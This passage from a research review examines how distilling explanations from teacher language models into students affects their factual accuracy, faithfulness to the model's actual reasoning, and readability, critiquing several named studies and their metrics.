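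*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* found the opposite for news summaries. The study trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student on the finished summaries of different teachers, discarding only those with a broken format. The table shows the percentage of summaries that the three judges found faithful to the article.

| Student | All 93 articles | 22 short articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 70 | 64 |
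| After learning from a reasoning model | 73 | 55 |
| After learning from an ordinary instruction-following model | 78 | 74 |
| After learning from a larger model through a commercial service | 66 | 36 |

The 8-billion-parameter reasoning and instruction-following teachers both scored 96 per cent, so neither passed on most of its reliability. The study did not grade the larger teacher's own summaries. The untrained student scored 83 per cent when its prompt included two or three examples, higher than any of the distilled students.

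The reasoning model's students tended to invent details when an article was short and gave them little to summarise. One described a presidency as an "Obama-style conflict", which was not in the article. The difference between 55 and 74 per cent amounts to about four articles, so it only weakly suggests that the type of teacher matters. A clearer difference is that the reasoning model's students gave a specific takeaway for 69 per cent of articles, compared with 17 per cent for the instruction model's students. As with the film explanations, vaguer text contains fewer claims that could be false. A student that says little can therefore do well in an audit that reports only the share of false claims, even if its explanations no longer give enough reasons to support anything.

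### Does it help to fix every claim?

The two main audits suggest that explanations stay reliable when the training text determines every claim in them, and drift when engineers check only the answer. This hypothesis fits the headline figures and the news students, whose training summaries nobody checked for accuracy, but the details support it less well.

The headline figures measure different things. Kimi-K2.6 compared each medical step with medical knowledge, while most of the checks on Pan's student model compared its prose with its own sum. When Pan and colleagues compared the student's reasons with the statistical model's, agreement was closer to 80 per cent. That is still better than the medical student model's result, but the gap is much smaller.

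False claims in the training data are also unlikely to explain most of the errors in medicine. The judge found 17 per cent of the teacher's steps wrong on the test questions, and the clinician's labels suggest far fewer. If the training traces were of similar quality, removing every false step would have changed them only slightly, yet about half of the student's steps were wrong. The student had apparently learned to make the kinds of claims its teacher made without learning enough medicine to make them correctly, and better-checked traces wouldn't supply that knowledge. The film student is further evidence, since readers judged it more reliable than its teacher although nobody had checked its training text.

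A better predictor may be whether the student can work out each claim from its input and from patterns that recur in training. Pan's student had an unusually easy task. The average of 0.2289 is the same for every pupil, and a private school always contributes −0.0463, so the student could learn such values from thousands of examples. The interaction is harder because it depends on two characteristics and appeared in fewer training texts. The student often omitted it or, in the printed example, reversed it. Medical questions keep requiring new facts, and a short news article doesn't supply enough of them. On this view, fixing every claim helps mainly when the claims follow a rule the student can learn.

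This explanation rests on comparisons between studies with different students, tasks and standards. A direct test would be to train two copies of one student on the same medical questions, with traces of equal length from the same teacher. Experts would correct every step in one copy's traces, while software would check only the final answers in the other's. If the explanation is right, the first copy should make far fewer false claims on new questions. If the student's knowledge is the limit, the two copies should make nearly the same number.

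## Training students to explain faithfully and what it costs in readability

Correcting every step in a teacher's traces would address factual correctness. Other researchers have aimed for faithfulness by changing the training so that a model's explanation has to match whatever produced its answer. To tell whether explanations become harder to read as their faithfulness scores rise, a study has to measure both readability and faithfulness on the same model, but few of these studies asked people about the text. Several also trained small models without a larger teacher, so their results apply to distilled students only by analogy.

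### Making the answer depend on the explanation

In 2023, Wang, Wang and colleagues tried this with real students in *SCOTT*. They distilled GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, into 3-billion-parameter T5 models that wrote an explanation and then an answer. They expected two problems. First, the teacher's explanations might not support the answer. Of 100 explanations they checked from another model, GPT-3, 42 gave no information beyond the question and 37 failed to justify the answer. Second, the student might answer without using its own explanation, because it could often predict the answer from the question alone.

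To improve the teacher's explanations, they used contrastive decoding, which favours words that become more likely only when the teacher knows the answer. For each candidate token $t$, they calculated

$$G(t) = \log\frac{P(t \mid q, a^*, \text{text so far})}{P(t \mid q, a', \text{text so far})},$$

where $q$ is the question, $a^*$ is the correct answer and $a'$ is a wrong answer or a blank. The teacher then wrote the token with the highest total of $G(t)$ and its probability given the correct answer. Suppose "back" has a probability of 0.5 whichever answer the teacher sees, while "manual" has 0.2 with the correct answer and 0.05 with the wrong one. Then "back" scores 0.5 and "manual" scores 0.2 + 1.39, so the teacher writes "manual". Asked why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries, the ordinary teacher wrote that the back is a part of the body and not a fruit. With contrastive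 decoding, it wrote that manual labour can cause back pain.

Applied literally, this formula could produce clumsy prose, because even a very unlikely word gains 4.6 points if its probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001. Three annotators judged 100 of the teacher's explanations and found little sign of this. With contrast against a wrong answer, the share they considered grammatical fell from 99 to 97 per cent, and the share that supported the answer rose from 48 to 63 per cent. Grammar is a minimal test of readability, and nobody rated the students' explanations.

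The annotators may also have been lenient in judging whether an explanation supports its answer. They preferred one contrastive explanation that says a dozen pickles are bad for hypertension because they contain 0.5 grams of sodium and the recommended daily intake is 2,400 milligrams. But 0.5 grams is only about a fifth of that intake, so the figures support the opposite conclusion.

To stop the students from ignoring their explanations, Wang and colleagues added counterfactual training. The correct answer to whether black-tailed jackrabbits fear the European wildcat is no, because the wildcat does not prey on them. The teacher also wrote an explanation $r'$ claiming that it does. The student received the question with this false explanation already in place and had to answer yes. The loss for this part,

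$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\sum_i \log P_S(t_i \mid q, r', t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

runs over the tokens $t_i$ of the wrong answer, and the researchers added it to the ordinary loss. A label, "[Factual]" or "[Counterfactual]", marked each example. The same question now led to different answers after different explanations, so a student that looked only at the question would get some of them wrong.

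The table compares ordinary distillation with distillation that used both counterfactual training and contrastive decoding against wrong answers. The simulatability gain is in percentage points.

| Dataset | Simulatability gain | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 10.6 → 17.9 | 75.2 → 75.4 |
| StrategyQA | 19.4 → 29.4 | 61.5 → 60.8 |
| CREAK | 16.2 → 21.9 | 79.9 → 78.5 |
| QASC | 41.4 → 45.3 | 65.0 → 63.5 |

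Accuracy changed little. Wang and colleagues call their simulatability measure LAS, but they describe a plain difference in accuracy, without the correction for explanations that give away the answer. Many of their explanations end by stating the answer, so part of the improvement may mean only that the students more often gave the answer they had just written. Counterfactual training without contrastive decoding raised the gain on CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA but slightly lowered it on the other two datasets.

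A second test replaced half of the tokens in each explanation with random ones. On CommonsenseQA, this lowered accuracy by 12.3 points for the ordinary student and 61.0 points for the student with both changes. Accuracy fell by only 1.1 points for a student trained on human-written explanations, so its answers barely depended on them. The 61.0-point drop left accuracy at about 14 per cent, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options. That student's answers clearly depended on the text, but the low score on corrupted explanations does not show that its answers depended on the meaning of intact ones.

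Giving the students better explanations is a fairer test of that. When the researchers replaced each student's explanation with the teacher's explanation of the correct answer, accuracy on CREAK rose by 15.2 points for the ordinary student, 18.6 points with contrastive decoding alone and 20.1 points with both changes. Most of the extra gain therefore came from contrastive decoding, which improves the teacher's explanations.

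Larger students were more accurate but less faithful by the simulatability measure, whereas Siegel and colleagues found that larger models were better at mentioning the words that influenced their answers. Both findings could be true, because a larger model may be better at identifying what affected its answer and also at answering without its explanation.

Hendriks and colleagues later found that readers gave low ratings to students with counterfactual training alone. The students they rated highest also had counterfactual training, so it does not seem to prevent explanations that readers like. Nor do the low ratings establish that faithfulness makes explanations less readable. The two teams used different teachers, and combining their results would require evidence that both carried out counterfactual training in the same way.

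### Rewarding agreement between an explanation and its answer

Preference training uses pairs of a model's own outputs to teach it to make the better one in each pair more likely than the worse one. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) used this method to make a model's explanations depend on the same words in the question as its answers. They fine-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, without a teacher model.

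Each model answered a multiple-choice question and then wrote five explanations of its answer. A method called LIME estimated how much each word in the question contributed to the answer, by hiding words at random 500 times and fitting a simple model to the changes. It did the same for each explanation. The researchers ranked the words by their contribution and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation,

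$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $m$ is the number of words and $d_i$ is the difference between a word's two ranks. If a question had four words and only the top two swapped places, the correlation would be 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The explanations with the highest and lowest correlations formed the training pair.

On the common-sense questions in ECQA, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average correlation slightly, from 0.182 to 0.206, while its accuracy fell from 70.3 to 69.7 per cent. Choosing the best of the untrained model's five explanations would have worked much better, giving an average correlation of 0.313, but the calculation is too slow for everyday use.

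This study did collect human ratings. Three annotators scored 80 explanations across the models and datasets for plausibility on a three-point scale, and the average was 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones. Agreement rose without an obvious loss of plausibility, but the correlation had changed so little that any loss would have been hard to detect. Admoni and colleagues describe the ratings as a check on surface quality.

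Ordinary training on the same preferred explanations instead lowered the average correlation from 0.182 to 0.107, even though those explanations had scored well. This is worrying for distillation, because engineers usually select good explanations and train the student to imitate them. The researchers attribute the difference to the rejected examples, which ordinary training leaves out. They tested this with only one model and one dataset.

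It is also uncertain what the correlation measures. When the researchers replaced LIME with a method that uses gradients to measure how sensitive the output is to each word, the two methods chose the same best explanation about 20 per cent of the time and overlapped by about 60 per cent in their top three. Two random rankings of five explanations would agree that often on average, though the paper calls this moderate agreement. Training students with one method also did little to improve their faithfulness as measured by the other.

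Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, start from a simpler requirement, that an explanation should not support the opposite answer equally well. In their example, GPT-4 cites a hotel review's positive language both as evidence that the review is truthful and as evidence that it is deceptive. They measure consistency by the weight of evidence, which is how far the explanation $e$ shifts the odds towards the model's answer $a$:

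$$C(e) = \log\frac{M(a \mid q, e)}{M(\neg a \mid q, e)} - \log\frac{M(a \mid q)}{M(\neg a \mid q)}.$$

Here $M$ is the model's probability and $\neg a$ is the opposite answer. If a model gives "truthful" a probability of 0.80 and the explanation raises it to 0.90, the score is 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81. If the explanation lowers it to 0.60, the score is −0.98, even though the model would still answer "truthful". A positive score means only that the explanation makes the answer more probable, which is a far weaker requirement than logical sufficiency.

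Even so, most explanations failed, with negative scores for 62 per cent of those from Yi-1.5-9B, 75 per cent from Llama-2-13B and 86 per cent from Mistral-7B. The method may account for part of this. Zhao and Daumé had fine-tuned these models to classify reviews without explanations, so any extra text might have made them less certain. Scoring irrelevant text in the same way would show how large this effect is.

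Preference training raised the average consistency scores by 1.8 to 6.6 points on two sets of reviews. The paper's largest reported gain, 292.3 per cent, is a rise of 3.8 points from a baseline of only 1.3. Three of the six averages were still below zero after training. The better evidence comes from a training test that Pruthi and colleagues devised, which does not use the consistency score. With 10 or 20 training examples, the more consistent explanations raised a second model's F1 score by 1.5 to 9.7 points.

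### Training models to report what changed their answers

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) built their training explanations from measurements of each model's behaviour. They hid each word of an input in turn and found the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer. If the model calls "I hate waking up early" negative, that word might be "hate". The explanation could name the word, repeat the sentence with the word blacked out, or replace it with one that should reverse the answer, such as "love". An explanation passed the test if the corresponding edit changed the model's answer.

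The researchers fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2 without a teacher. On a sentiment task, training raised the larger model's pass rate from 14 to 26 per cent for naming the word, from 11 to 20 for blacking it out and from 30 to 60 for replacing it. Scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. The low rates do not necessarily mean that the explanations were bad, because removing one word often isn't enough to change an answer. Even the constructed explanations that named a word passed only 30 per cent of the time for the larger model.

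On the sentiment task, training the larger model only to name influential words also improved its explanations in two other styles, blacking out those words and rewriting sentences to reverse its answer. When Doi and colleagues moved the same model to new tasks, it still improved at naming words, by 4 to 7 points, but training in the other two styles transferred poorly. The words it named suited the task, such as "hate" and "love" for sentiment and "Iraq" and "Google" for news topics, so the model had not simply memorised a list.

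Some of these gains came with lower accuracy. When the larger model learned to name words in news stories, its accuracy at classifying their topics fell from 81.5 to 59.7 per cent. The researchers report no significant drop, but this one is large. A model that has become less certain might change its answer more readily when a word is removed, which would raise the score without improving the explanations. Accuracy rose on the sentiment task, so the larger model's gains there are easier to trust. These explanations are short, but a reader who sees only the word "Google" still has to work out why it matters.

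In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain their answers in ordinary prose. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own text and receives a reward for good results. They inserted into the question a word or a hint, such as that the user's teacher believes the answer is C, and recorded whether the answer changed. The model then explained its answer. It earned a reward if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. Half of the insertions changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned them would earn only half of the rewards.

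The table gives the correlation between influence and mention (the phi-CCT score) for each kind of insertion, after training on that kind.

| Insertion and model | Before training | After, same datasets | After, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Words, Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Hints, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Hints, Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

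Both models learned to disclose hints, and Qwen did so at least as well on new datasets. What they learned about inserted words hardly carried over to new datasets. The gains themselves are also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers decided which insertions were influential before training and did not update these labels as the models changed. If a hint no longer affects the trained model, an explanation that mentions it may earn credit for describing the model before training.

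Training on ordinary labelled examples worked less well. It taught models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer, but their explanations still left the influence out. A student may therefore be able to detect an influence without reporting it in its explanation.

The explanations became shorter after reinforcement training, especially when they did not mention the insertion. Cheah and colleagues warn that this may remove context that people need. Some readers might prefer the shorter text, but the researchers collected no ratings. The shorter length is unlikely to explain the higher scores, because terse and verbose styles can score equally well when half of the insertions are influential.

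One of their examples shows that the reward doesn't measure readability or logic. A question asks what Remy will want to do next after hurrying to give directions. Inserting the odd word "tutorially" into one option made the model switch to another option, that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. After training, one model explained that Remy would not worry about whether the directions were accurate or "organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward because it contains the inserted word, but it is clumsy and contradicts the option the model had chosen. The untrained model's explanation didn't support that option either, so training had not necessarily damaged the logic.

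### Matching the teacher's explanations as well as its answers

Image classifiers offer another approach. Their explanations are often heat maps, which software calculates from the network's internal activity to show which parts of an image contributed to the answer. Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, trained students to reproduce the teacher's heat maps as well as its outputs. They added a second term to the usual distillation loss:

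$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} + \lambda\,\big[1 - \cos(E_T, E_S)\big].$$

$E_T$ and $E_S$ are the teacher's and the student's heat maps for the class the teacher predicts, and $\lambda$ weights the match between them.

With 50 training images per class, the extra term raised a distilled student's agreement with its teacher from 55.5 to 61.7 per cent and its accuracy from 49.8 to 54.9 per cent. With the full training set, agreement rose only from 81.2 to 81.6 per cent and accuracy did not change. Explanations therefore helped most when the student had few training examples.

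Matching the teacher's heat maps also helped when the training examples allowed a shortcut. In one dataset, the training images showed waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so a student could classify them by the background alone. The teacher had learned to use the birds themselves. On test images with the backgrounds swapped, matching the teacher's heat maps raised one student's accuracy from 20.5 to 32.2 per cent. This is still below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, but the student had become less dependent on the background.

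Parchami-Araghi and colleagues judged interpretability by comparing the heat maps with boxes drawn around the objects. One teacher kept most of the highlighting inside the boxes but covered the objects poorly. By learning to copy its explanations, the student picked up the weakness along with the strength. The share of highlighting inside the boxes rose from 60.1 to 71.1 per cent, while a measure of how well the highlighted area matched the box fell from 31.6 to 24.8.

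This method is hard to apply to written explanations. A heat map is computed from the student's own processing of the image, so the student can change the map only by changing that processing. A language model can learn to write its teacher's explanation and still reach its answer in another way.

### One record for checking and one summary for readers

The studies in this section provide little evidence about readers.

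| Study | Distilled in the study? | Judgements of the text or images |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Three annotators, 100 of the teacher's explanations |
| Admoni and colleagues | No | Three annotators, 80 explanations |
| Zhao and Daumé | No | No human ratings |
| Doi and colleagues | No | No human ratings |
| Cheah and colleagues | No | No human ratings |
| Parchami-Araghi and colleagues | Yes | Comparison with boxes around objects |

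Bhambri and colleagues propose training on whatever trace works best and writing a separate explanation for people. One text would then not have to serve both purposes. The student would keep a full record, as long and repetitive as logical sufficiency requires, for experts or software to check. Readers would get a short summary, which developers could adjust to suit them without changing the record. None of these studies tested such a pair, so the case for it rests mainly on argument.

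The nearest evidence comes from a test in which Admoni's team used the original model to answer and the trained model to write the explanations. On ECQA, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average correlation from 0.182 to 0.202, nearly as much as using the trained model for both jobs. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it rose only from 0.225 to 0.227, compared with 0.247 when the trained model did both. On new datasets, a separate explainer sometimes made agreement worse. Separating the jobs can therefore weaken the connection between the explanation and the answer.

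A summary can also hide errors. Suppose the student that miscounted Ana's 19 days as 9 puts the 9 in its record but writes the summary "She returned a full-price kettle within thirty days and has her receipt". This summary is readable, true and logically sufficient under the shop's rule, but it leaves out the miscount, so someone deciding whether to trust the student would be better off with the record.

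Omissions are another risk, as when GPT-4o mentioned only three of the eight reasons behind a degree plan. Software could catch additions by checking that every claim in a summary also appears in the record, much as Pan and colleagues checked their student's prose against its sum, but this check would miss omissions. To find omissions, a tester could give one group of readers the summary and another the record, then ask both about altered cases, such as a customer who has lost her receipt. If the summary group did worse, the summary probably left out something important.

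Neither check would show that the record is faithful. The student that approves every refund question containing the word "receipt" could still write a perfect record of the three conditions, and an accurate summary of that record would be just as misleading.
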